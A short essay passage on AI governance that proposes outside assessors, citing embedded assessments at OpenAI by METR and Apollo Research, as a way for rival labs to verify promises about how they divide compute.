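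Labs can let outsiders check such claims without publishing their research plans. In November 2026 four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began assessments inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. An assessor with similar access could check a promised share of compute against the internal dashboard that shows OpenAI's researchers how the company divides its chips. If rival labs admitted the same assessor, each could also find out whether the others were exploring. The two labs in the game would need to know this before either could trust an agreement.
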